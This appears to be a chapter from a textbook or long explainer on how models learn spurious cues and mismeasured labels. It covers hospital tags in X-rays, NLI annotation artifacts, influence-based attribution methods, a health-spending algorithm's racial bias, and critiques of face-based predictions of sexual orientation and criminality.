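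Hospital A's tag is on 71.4% of the sick patients' images (1,000 of 1,400) and 11.6% of the healthy patients' images (1,000 of 8,600). The tag ranks a pair correctly when the sick patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, which has a probability of 0.714 × 0.884 = 0.631. Both patients come from the same hospital with a probability of 0.336, and these ties count as half, which adds 0.168. A model that uses only the tag, and nothing about the lungs, therefore has an AUC of 0.631 + 0.168, or about 0.80.

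The real figure in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues was higher, at 0.861. The problem also went beyond pneumonia. Fluid around the lungs appeared in 46.1% of Mount Sinai's images and 11.9% of the NIH's, and an enlarged heart in 33.7% and 2.5%. Lung nodules were more common at the NIH, at 5.6% compared with 1.3% at Mount Sinai. Recognising the hospital therefore helps a network predict several diagnoses.

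### Words that give away the answer

Similar cues appear in datasets for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. To make two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers gave premises to paid online workers, who wrote one hypothesis for each label.

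In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier using only the hypothesis from each example. The hypothesis alone doesn't determine how it relates to the premise, but the classifier labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it labelled 53.9% and 52.3% correctly, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

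To find out which words gave the labels away, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

PMI = log [ p(word and label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The PMI is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as they would by chance. For A's tag and pneumonia, the PMI is log(0.10 / (0.20 × 0.14)), or about 1.27. In the language datasets, "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were associated with the contradiction label. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, and words such as "tall", "sad" and "because" with neutral.

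The workers' instructions probably explain some of these cues. SNLI's guidelines used the example of two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment mentioned animals outdoors, and the sample neutral sentence said the puppies were running to catch a stick. Many workers seem to have copied these methods, replacing a specific word with a general one or adding a purpose. The word "cat" was associated with contradiction, probably because many of the original photographs showed dogs and mentioning a cat was an easy way to contradict them.

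No single word accounts for the classifier's success. Of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction in MultiNLI, the most common appeared in only 7.6% of the contradictions. The length of the hypothesis also helped the classifier. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three stronger models that read both sentences. The best model scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set but only 72.7% on the examples the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. This suggests the models also used the cues, although those examples may be harder for other reasons too.

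### Common cues, rare cues and unknown cues

PMI treats a word that occurs five times like one that occurs 5,000 times, so researchers who use it have to choose a cut-off for rare words. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replace the cut-off with a statistical test:

z = (observed rate − expected rate) / √(expected rate × (1 − expected rate) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of times the feature occurs. For A's tag, the observed rate is 0.50, the expected rate is 0.14 and *n* is 2,000, so z is about 46. When Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, they required a z of about 5, because with so many words some will show a fairly large difference by chance. A very large number of words passed, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to", "there" and "near".

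They also show why collecting more data in the same way does not help. Suppose "amazing" is equally likely to occur in positive and negative film reviews, but the people assembling a dataset discard a share *r* of the negative reviews that contain it and draw again. The proportion of reviews with "amazing" that are positive then becomes

1 / (2 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the proportion is 67% however many reviews they collect, but z rises from about 3.3 with 100 such reviews to about 33 with 10,000. The larger dataset makes the bias easier to detect without reducing it.

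Even weak cues can affect a model. Gardner and colleagues tested a model trained on SNLI with sentence pairs in which one sentence was a single word and the other was empty. The model's average probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher when the word had a high z for that label than when it had a low z. For RTE, a smaller dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. These inputs are unlike anything in the training data, so the effect on ordinary sentences may differ.

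Gardner and colleagues go further and argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because meaning depends on how words combine. This is a stricter use of the term than the one here. The word "amazing" probably goes with praise in film reviews everywhere, and they accept that a model can sensibly use it if the aim is only to sort reviews. Relying on the word becomes a problem when someone takes the model's score as evidence that it understands language. So a count can show that a feature predicts a label, but whether the feature is spurious depends on where the correlation comes from and what people want the model to do.

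Counting the examples that go against a cue also helps. A hypothesis that follows from its premise can contain *never* or *nobody*, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that only 1,521 of MultiNLI's 206,175 training examples (less than 1%) are entailments with a negation word. Training therefore rarely penalises a model for treating negation as a sign that the hypothesis does not follow.

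A person can count only the features that someone has thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find features automatically in datasets of human preferences, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. These networks break a text's internal representation into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Across seven datasets, a small number of interpretable features accounted for most of the predictability of the preferences. Users of the website LMArena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Relabelling the harmful examples and training on the corrected data improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance.

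### Reading the influential examples

Counting features across the whole dataset does not show what affected a particular prediction. To investigate this, a reader can look for features shared by the training examples with the highest influence scores for that prediction.

The reader needs to compare those examples with the right group. Suppose the 20 most influential X-rays for a prediction of pneumonia all show sick patients, and 14 have hospital A's tag. The right comparison is with other sick patients, 71% of whom have the tag, so 20 sick patients drawn at random would also include about 14 with it. Comparing the 20 X-rays with the whole dataset, where only 20% have the tag, would make the 14 look like strong evidence that the tag mattered.

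The shared feature was much easier to see in a case from Koh and Liang, who trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data had 127 features for each of about 20,000 patients. Only 24 patients were children under ten, and three of those had returned. Koh and Liang deliberately removed 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving four children, three of whom had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set.

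Inspecting the model's weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 features had larger weights than the one indicating that a patient was a child. Koh and Liang then picked a child whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly and calculated the influence of every training example on that prediction. The four children in the training data each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The three who had returned pushed the model towards the wrong prediction, while the fourth pushed it strongly towards the correct one.

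Counting would probably not have revealed this. Half of all the patients in the training set had returned, so at least three of any four patients would do so by chance about 31% of the time. Influence scores can therefore reveal a feature that is too rare for a statistical test. But this was a favourable case, because the model was simple and no other patients in the dataset were like the children. With 400 misleading examples instead of four, each one would have much less influence.

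Influential examples can also share a pattern other than a single word or column. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT on 10,000 MultiNLI examples to distinguish entailment from everything else. They tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, whether or not the premise entails it.

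One query paired a passive sentence, in which the manager was encouraged by the secretary, with its active version. The model correctly answered "entailment", but the most supportive training examples included two pairs that don't show how the passive works. One was a pair of identical sentences, "Because you're having fun", and the other was about doing something now and thinking later. In both pairs, as in the query, the premise and hypothesis used many of the same words.

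To measure this pattern, Han and colleagues took each query and fitted a curve to all the training examples:

word overlap = *a* × influence² + *b* × influence + *c*

If *a* is large and positive, the examples with the strongest influence in either direction have the most overlap. *a* averaged 0.00328 for HANS queries that the model labelled as entailment and 0.00065 for ordinary MultiNLI queries, so overlap seems to matter much less for natural sentences. When the researchers added "not" to HANS hypotheses, *a* fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053 for overlap and rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027 for negation.

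These results show that the influential examples change sensibly with the query. They do not explain why the model gave one answer rather than the other, because *a* was almost the same (0.00330) for HANS queries that the model labelled as not entailed. Han and colleagues regard a shared feature as "necessary" but not "sufficient" evidence that the model used it.

They also removed the most supportive 10% of the training examples for each query and retrained the model. Its confidence in its original answer fell by 11.6 percentage points on average, while removing a random 10% changed it by only 0.1 points. This supports the influence scores, but it does not show that word overlap caused the drop, because the removed examples may have had other things in common. Testing that would require removing examples with high overlap, regardless of their influence.

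### Marking the features that carried the influence

We can calculate which features of a training example affected its influence on a prediction, so the reader doesn't have to guess. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) calls this training-feature attribution. A saliency map, by contrast, marks features of the query.

The marked feature may be missing from the query. Suppose a logistic model adds 1 to its total for a cloudy lung and 3 for hospital A's tag, then subtracts 2. The query is a sick patient from another hospital with a cloudy lung and no tag. The total is −1, which gives a 0.27 probability of illness, so the model wrongly classifies the patient as healthy. One training example is a sick patient from hospital A with both features, for whom the probability is 0.88.

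Multiplying the training example's gradient by the query's gradient, as TracIn does at each checkpoint, gives a score of 0.17. Erasing the tag from the training image raises the score to 1.07, because the model then makes a large error on that image and would learn much more from its cloudy lung. Erasing the cloudy lung instead raises the score only to 0.20. The tag has a much larger effect because it let the model get the training image right without relying much on the lung. A saliency map of the query could not mark the tag, because the query has no tag.

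Erasing every feature in turn would take a long time, so researchers usually compute the gradient of the influence score with respect to all the features at once. For text, they use the gradient for each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Pezeshkpour and colleagues' full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a set of queries, preferably difficult ones that the model gets wrong.
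2. For each query, score the training examples and keep those with the highest and lowest scores.
3. Use gradients to find the words in those examples that most affected their scores.
4. Count which words come up most often, or highlight them in the text so that a person can look for a broader pattern.
5. Change the suspected feature in new inputs and check whether the predictions change.

They first tried this on film reviews, some of which contain a rating such as 8/10. The task was to judge the reviewer's opinion from the text, but a model can use the rating instead. Replacing each rating with its opposite, such as 1 with 9, reversed the prediction for 34 of 100 test reviews. They then checked how often each method's top five words included a number from 1 to 10. Saliency maps of the test reviews did so 64% or 78% of the time, depending on the type of map. Training-feature attribution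 did so 48% to 99% of the time across six variants. A method that gave every word in the influential reviews equal importance found no ratings.

The new method had a clearer advantage in detecting word overlap. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis is also in the premise, so a saliency map of the query cannot distinguish shared words from others. In training examples, only some words appear in both sentences. The top-ranked training word was a shared word in 38% to 40% of cases when the method chose training examples by relative influence, and in 72% to 81% when it chose them by similarity, compared with 16.7% for a random word. Similarity can select examples that had no effect on the model, so its higher percentages are weaker evidence about what caused the prediction.

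Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found cues that nobody had reported. For a model that detects hate speech in tweets, reading the influential tweets revealed no obvious pattern, but training-feature attribution picked out "@", "!", "you", "is", "white" and "trash". Hiding "white" changed 33.3% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, and hiding "!" changed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word.

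The other case concerned a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. For questions like "Is X the same as Y?", the influential training examples often had the same form. When the researchers asked instead whether X and Y are the same, which should not change any answer, 10% of the answers changed. When they asked whether X is different from Y, every answer should have changed, but only 23% did.

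### Whether people find the bias

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the methods on nine graduate students who had worked with similar models. They planted cues in film reviews used for training. In one version, they added one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "mysterious", to positive reviews. Other versions used first names or pronouns. Each student saw ten reviews that a model had misclassified, with one kind of explanation, and tried to identify the planted words. The students did this three times, each time with a different kind of explanation and cue, and could test their guesses by typing new text into the model.

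| What the students saw | Planted cues found | Tests of the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 minutes |
| Important words in the misclassified review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 minutes |
| Important words in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 minutes |

Students who had only the influential reviews mostly gave up early, which is the clearest evidence that a plain list of examples can fail as an explanation, even for people with relevant training. The advantage of training-feature attribution over ordinary highlighting is less certain, because there were only nine students and they spent more time using training-feature attribution. Even with the best method, the students found fewer than half of the cues, although they knew that the cues were words and that some were present.

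### Marking regions of training images

Bacha and George extended the method to images in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025). Like Hanawa and colleagues, they score training images by how similar in direction their gradients are to the query's. They then calculate how each pixel affects the score. The resulting map is noisy, so they average the maps from about 50 copies of the training image, each with random noise added.

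The maps depend on the query. When a training image contained both a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person for a query labelled as a person and the dog for a query labelled as a dog. In another case, the model misclassified a sheep as a dog. One of the training images that contributed most to the error showed both animals, and the map highlighted the dog.

To test whether the marked pixels mattered, Bacha and George took images that a small network had not trained on. They kept only the most important pixels of each, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. With the top 20% of the pixels, the loss on the query fell by 0.078 on average, while with a random 20% it rose by 0.083. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they kept 70%. This shows that the marked pixels affect what the network would learn next,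 but not that they affected what it had already learned, because the images were not part of its earlier training.

Bacha and George also planted a bias by putting a red square in the corner of training images of sheep but not cows. The model then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. A standard saliency map of one such mistake highlighted the sheep, which gave no hint of the cause. The most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and their maps highlighted the square.

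In a further test, they added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs. As the share rose, the model mistook more patched ships for dogs, and more of the highlighted pixels fell inside the patch, so the maps reflected the model's growing reliance on it. But a bright square that is always in the same corner is about the easiest bias to see on a map. A difference in contrast across the whole X-ray would be much harder to recognise. Bacha and George also note that some saliency maps look much the same after the model's parameters are randomised, so a convincing map is not enough evidence by itself.

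### Bias in the data and bias in the model

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the odds that a MultiNLI example is a contradiction are 2.86 times higher if it contains "never". They point out that we cannot infer from this whether a model trained on the dataset relies on the word.

Testing whether a model uses a feature requires changing the feature while leaving the model alone. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model suggest possible cues, written as short computer programs, such as a test for whether a sentence contains a certain word. They keep the cues that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the dataset. They then check whether the model wrongly predicts that label more often when the cue is present but the correct label is different, as with healthy patients whose images carry hospital A's tag. Finally, a language model rewrites examples to remove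 the cue without changing the correct answer, and a second one checks the meaning. If the probability of the associated label falls, they conclude that the model used the cue.

Of ten cues in MultiNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a similar model, used six. Both models had trained on the same data, but RoBERTa did not use the cues for contradiction that BERT used. In two datasets of film reviews, the method found cues that correlated with the labels but none that the models used. The rewriting may change more than the intended cue, so these results depend on how well the second model checks the rewrites.

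A model can also rely on a feature that is not associated with any label across the dataset. In the yes-or-no questions, the form "Is X the same as Y?" was not associated with either answer, yet the model's answers depended on the wording. Counting how often each form appeared with each label would not have revealed this bias.

To find out whether a bias in the data caused the model to rely on a feature, researchers have to change the data and retrain. In the invented X-ray dataset, we could discard 7,200 of hospital B's healthy patients at random, so that both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 50% and the tag no longer helped predict pneumonia. We would train one model on the remaining 2,800 images and another on 2,800 images drawn at random from the full dataset. The two training sets should be the same size because a smaller dataset can lower a model's score by itself. Then we would test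 both models on new patients from the two hospitals in their original proportions, and on patients from a third hospital. If the balanced model scored much lower at the original two hospitals but as well or better at the third, the other model had learned to rely on the hospital because of the imbalance. If the two models performed alike at all three hospitals, the imbalance had little effect.

Zech and colleagues came close to running this test, because they compared five groups, each with 20,000 patients and the same overall pneumonia rate. The "hospital alone" column shows the result of applying the calculation for A's tag to each group.

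| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same hospital systems | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network's score at its home hospitals rose as the imbalance grew in either direction. If Mount Sinai's cases had been easier to recognise, moving the cases to the NIH should have lowered the score. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest score runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

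Removing the examples that contain a cue is riskier than balancing them. Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would make the word predict that a sentence is neutral or entailed. Similarly, deleting hospital A's 1,000 sick patients would turn its tag into a sign of good health. Erasing the tag from the images would not be enough if the model could recognise the hospital in other ways, as Zech's network could. Balancing the disease rates deals with both the tag and any other signs of the hospital.

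Retraining a model on data balanced for a cue can also repair the model, which gives further evidence that it had relied on that cue. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only the last layer of their models on groups balanced for such cues. Accuracy on HANS rose by up to 12.58 percentage points, but balancing did not help for film reviews, where the models had not used the cues.

Researchers can even balance a dataset without naming the cue. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, slightly alters each training example and checks whether the trained model's prediction changes. Predictions change more often for examples that go against a cue, because the model has fitted those examples one by one instead of by the shared rule. On Waterbirds, a set of images in which the background usually matches the kind of bird, rebalancing with this method raised the lowest accuracy of any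 group from 57.3% to 80.8%. Rebalancing with the true groups raised it to 85.8%. The method corrects much of the problem, but someone still has to look at the examples to discover that the background is the cue.

Balancing requires enough examples without the cue, which medical practice sometimes makes rare. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues note that many NIH images labelled as showing the condition also show the tube. A network that learned to detect the tube might miss the collapsed lung of someone who has just arrived in the emergency department.

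## Checking whether a model learned the real-world construct

Balancing the disease rates between hospitals can stop a network from using the hospital to predict disease, but it doesn't show that the network has learned to recognise pneumonia. Mount Sinai's looser labels included possible as well as definite cases, so a network could predict the labels very well and still be wrong about who had pneumonia.

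Social scientists call what a label is meant to measure a construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that machine learning needs the methods social scientists use to check such measurements. Nobody can directly observe a construct like health need or socioeconomic status, so people infer it from things they can observe. The simplest way is to pick one measurable quantity, a proxy, and treat it as the construct. For example, treating income as socioeconomic status underestimates the status of an artist with a large fortune and a small income.

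Collecting more records in the same way does not correct mistakes of this kind, because it repeats them. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that measured monthly income over a rolling one-month window. A person who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could lose benefits because the system counted both payments as one month's income.

Construct validity is the degree to which measurements capture the construct and are useful for the intended purpose. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The table shows how each applies to income as a measure of socioeconomic status.

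| Aspect | Question | Income as a measure of socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Yes, a chief executive scores higher than a barista |
| Content validity | Do they capture the whole construct and nothing else? | No, they leave out wealth, education and occupation |
| Convergent validity | Do they agree with established measures? | Partly, because fuller measures also include income |
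| Discriminant validity | Are they related to other constructs only as much as they should be? | They should be somewhat related to gender and more closely to race |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related things that nobody used to produce them? | Somewhat, for example what people buy |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they support what researchers expect of the construct? | Mostly, but students from rich families have low incomes and good health |
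| Consequential validity | What happens when people use them? | A wealthy artist might get aid meant for the poor |

A measurement also has to be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models that grade other models' answers. It links random errors to poor reliability and systematic errors to poor validity.

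### Why a high test score is not enough

Developers usually test a model on held-out examples from the same dataset as its training data. The test compares the model's answers with labels that people produced in the same way as the training labels, so it cannot detect a fault that both sets of labels share.

Suppose a model agrees with a yes-or-no label for 95% of test patients, and the label is right about the illness for 80% of all test patients. The model could be right about the illness for anywhere from 75% to 85% of patients. It is right for 75% if it disagrees with the label only where the label is right, and for 85% if it disagrees only where the label is wrong. The test score doesn't distinguish these cases because it counts every disagreement with the label as a mistake.

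Comparing a model with other models may not help either. The risk scores in Anik's bail example came from COMPAS, a commercial system that defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, this counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. COMPAS would probably agree with other systems that rely on arrests, but they would all share this flaw. A model that learns to reproduce COMPAS scores measures crime even less directly, because it predicts the scores rather than the arrests.

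### What has to be true

A model has learned a construct only if its label measures the construct, some feature predicts the label because of the construct, and the model uses that feature. Training data can help check each condition, but it is not enough to establish any of them.

| Condition | What the training data can show | What else people need |
|---|---|---|
| The label measures the construct | What the label records, and whether it agrees with other measurements in the dataset | Knowledge of how people produced the label, and an independent measurement |
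| The feature predicts the label because of the construct | That they go together, and whether they do so within each source | Knowledge of how people collected the data, or new data collected differently |
| The model uses the feature | Which features were available, and which appear in influential examples | An experiment that changes the feature, or changes the data and retrains the model |

Data alone cannot show why a feature predicts a label, because different causes can produce the same data. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of a dataset about work visas. A person's country might affect both their religion and their chance of getting a visa, and religion might or might not also affect that chance. Without further assumptions, the records could look identical in both cases, so researchers need experiments or expert knowledge to tell them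 apart.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used system. It predicted each patient's medical spending in the coming year and used that prediction as a measure of health need.

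An example shows what can go wrong. Suppose care for one group of patients costs $1,000 a year per illness, and care for another group, which has more trouble getting to a doctor, costs $600. A model that predicts spending perfectly will predict $3,000 for a patient in the first group with three illnesses and for a patient in the second group with five. It will also predict spending perfectly for every new patient, as long as the difference in access remains.

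Obermeyer and colleagues looked for such a difference among 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They checked whether, for an outcome *Y*,

average *Y* of White patients with a given score = average *Y* of Black patients with the same score

For spending, this was roughly true, so the system was unbiased by this test. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost $35,541 a year on average and White patients cost $34,059.

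The score underestimated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. This happened because the system predicted spending, and Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. Predicting spending more accurately therefore meant underestimating Black patients' needs more.

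To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total spending and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Since only the label differed, this is strong evidence that the choice of label caused much of the gap. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on spending.

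Doctors, who had the final say for many patients, corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the programme had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Anyone who looked at the training labels could have seen that they recorded spending. But the inputs left out race, so the training data alone could not have revealed the racial gap. The researchers needed hospital records of race and health to find it, and evidence beyond those records to explain it. They suggest that the causes include barriers such as transport, jobs and childcare, as well as mistrust and discrimination. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, in which patients with a Black doctor accepted more of the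 recommended preventive care.

### Sexual orientation and photographs

In 2017, Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang of Stanford University announced that a neural network could distinguish gay people from straight people by their faces. They used 35,326 photographs from a dating website. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the model identified which was which 81% of the time. For women, the figure was 71%. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%.

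The Conversation quotes their claim that the results gave "strong support" to prenatal hormone theory, which attributes both sexual orientation and certain facial features to hormones in the womb. The results would support that theory only if the model used the structure of the face. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell looked at composites of the photographs and found more superficial differences. The average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, and the average gay man seemed to wear glasses.

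They then asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about themselves. Straight women wore more eyeshadow than lesbians, and gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than straight people. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard or moustache than those attracted to men. Guessing which of two women was a lesbian from eyeshadow alone was right 63% of the time. Using seven questions, mostly about makeup, hair and glasses, raised this to 70%, almost the network's score with one photograph. Guessing from height, a physical difference, was right only 51% of the time.

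Camera angle could explain apparent differences in face shape. A photograph from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think straight men tend to take their pictures from this angle. The survey shows that how people present themselves provides enough information to account for the network's score, but it cannot show what information the network used, because the researchers did not alter the photographs or retrain the model.

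Kosinski and Wang reply in an *Author Note*, last updated in 2022, that they had tried to exclude superficial cues. Their network came from a system that recognises the same person in different photographs, which should make it rely on lasting features. It did about as well on photographs from Facebook. Heatmaps showed that it used the face and not the background. The outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of over 70% for men and over 60% for women.

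These replies narrow the possible explanations but do not rule out that the model relied on how people present themselves in photos. People choose their Facebook pictures too. A heatmap that highlights the face also highlights glasses, beards and makeup, and the outline of the face changes with the camera angle. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same face-recognition network's output could be used to tell, with 92% accuracy, whether a person was smiling, so the network had not discarded temporary features.

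In *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2019) repeated the work with 20,910 photographs from dating websites in many countries. With one photograph, the AUC was 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women. A model given only the positions of facial features scored 0.62 and 0.72. Leuner then shrank each photograph to a grid of five by five pixels, which leaves little more than the main colours of the face and its surroundings. A model trained on these blurred images scored about the same as the one based on facial features, with 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women.

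Some of Leuner's results suggest that the model did not rely on particular cues. Sexual orientation correlated only weakly with each angle of the head, at most 0.16, though the model could have used several angles together. After Leuner balanced the photographs of men so that half of each group had facial hair, a retrained model still scored 0.67, and balancing glasses gave the same result. So the model did not need facial hair or glasses, though it could have used other cues. Leuner also tested photographs of three people who had changed their appearance to look more stereotypically gay or straight. The predictions stayed the same, but six photographs are too few to show much.

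The outline of the face was among the best predictors in the original study but among the worst in Leuner's. This counts against a biological explanation, although Leuner's subjects were younger and came from more varied backgrounds. Leuner concludes that the results do not settle how much the predictions depend on facial structure and how much on grooming and lifestyle. The title of a second replication, Dawei Wang's *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), emphasizes presentation.

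The labels raise a separate problem. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) object to taking something social out of context, and Leuner notes their criticism that two categories oversimplify sexual orientation. Kosinski and Wang answer that leaving out bisexual people does not affect the finding that a model can distinguish the other two groups. That is correct, but leaving them out limits what the model can have learned.

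Wang and Kosinski have since put less weight on biology. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), Kosinski said that facial images contain many non-biological factors, such as self-presentation and head position. The *Author Note* says that the study was never meant to test the hormone theory, and that its main point was the danger to privacy. That danger doesn't depend on how the model works. If the predictions are accurate enough, a government could identify gay people from eyeshadow as readily as from bone structure. The claim about hormones needs much more evidence, because it depends on why the photographs differ.

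### Criminality and identity photographs

In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) claimed to distinguish criminals from other men with nearly 90% accuracy. Their photographs of criminals came from police and public security departments, while those of other men came from the internet. As with the COVID-19 images, the model could have used any difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart.

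Critics noticed that in the few photographs the paper printed, the men without convictions wore white collars and seemed to smile slightly. Wu and Zhang replied that they had cropped the images to the face before training, so the collars could not have mattered. They had controlled for obvious expressions such as smiles, but not for faint ones. Their reply answers the point about collars, but faint expressions or the difference in sources could still explain the result.

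Even if a feature worked on photographs from a single source, the label would still be a problem. The police records show who had been convicted or was wanted, which is not the same as who had committed crimes. If people with certain faces are more likely to be suspected or convicted, a model could learn this prejudice and appear to confirm it.

### When nobody can name the feature

Sometimes the label is sound and the model works on new data, but nobody knows what information it uses. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. It distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors knew of no difference that would let them do the same.

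The result could have come from some quirk of the photographs, so it needs testing on other data. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 84,743 images from a British research database and tested it on 252 from a London eye hospital. It predicted sex correctly for 78.6% of the hospital images. Accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease in the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina. This suggests the fovea matters for the prediction, though disease may also affect other parts of the image.

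Doctors could not see what distinguished a man's retina from a woman's, so showing them influential training examples would have been little help. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, instead used visualisations of a trained network to suggest 14 possible differences. Nine of these held up on a separate dataset, and five of those nine held up on another. Men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and more junctions, vessels that covered more of one quadrant, and a darker area around the optic nerve. Ophthalmologists had done no better than chance at recognising sex, but they did significantly better after training on these features.

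This is good evidence that men's and women's retinas differ in visible ways. It does not prove that the original network used these five differences, because the researchers measured them in eyes and did not change them in the network's inputs.

Race in medical images is a harder case. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC, including on images from other hospitals, was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from such images.

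The researchers tested several explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diseases and breast density each predicted it with an AUC of 0.61. The networks still predicted race well when the researchers hid the densest bone by capping pixel brightness, and when they filtered the images until people could no longer recognise them as X-rays. No single part of the body or level of detail accounted for the result.

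These tests rule out each factor as a complete explanation, but a network can combine many weak cues. About 42 independent cues, each with an AUC of 0.6, would together reach 0.95 if they follow bell curves of equal width. A search for one hidden feature might therefore fail because no single feature explains the network's performance.

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (Lotter, 2024) partly explains how the networks recognise race. It shows that technical settings for taking and processing the images affected the predictions of race in two widely used datasets. These effects partly reflected differences in how the datasets represented racial groups. Adjusting for the settings also reduced a known tendency of diagnostic models to miss disease in some groups. Lotter expects that many other factors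 also contribute to the recognition of race.

### Sullivan's case for evidence outside the model

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about, often limits how well we can understand the world from the model. Examining the model's inner workings does not supply this evidence.

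She compares Kosinski and Wang's network with one that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. The two networks use roughly the same method and are about equally opaque, so opacity cannot explain why the melanoma model can help us understand its subject more. The difference is that doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, whereas the evidence that facial structure indicates sexual orientation is weak and disputed.

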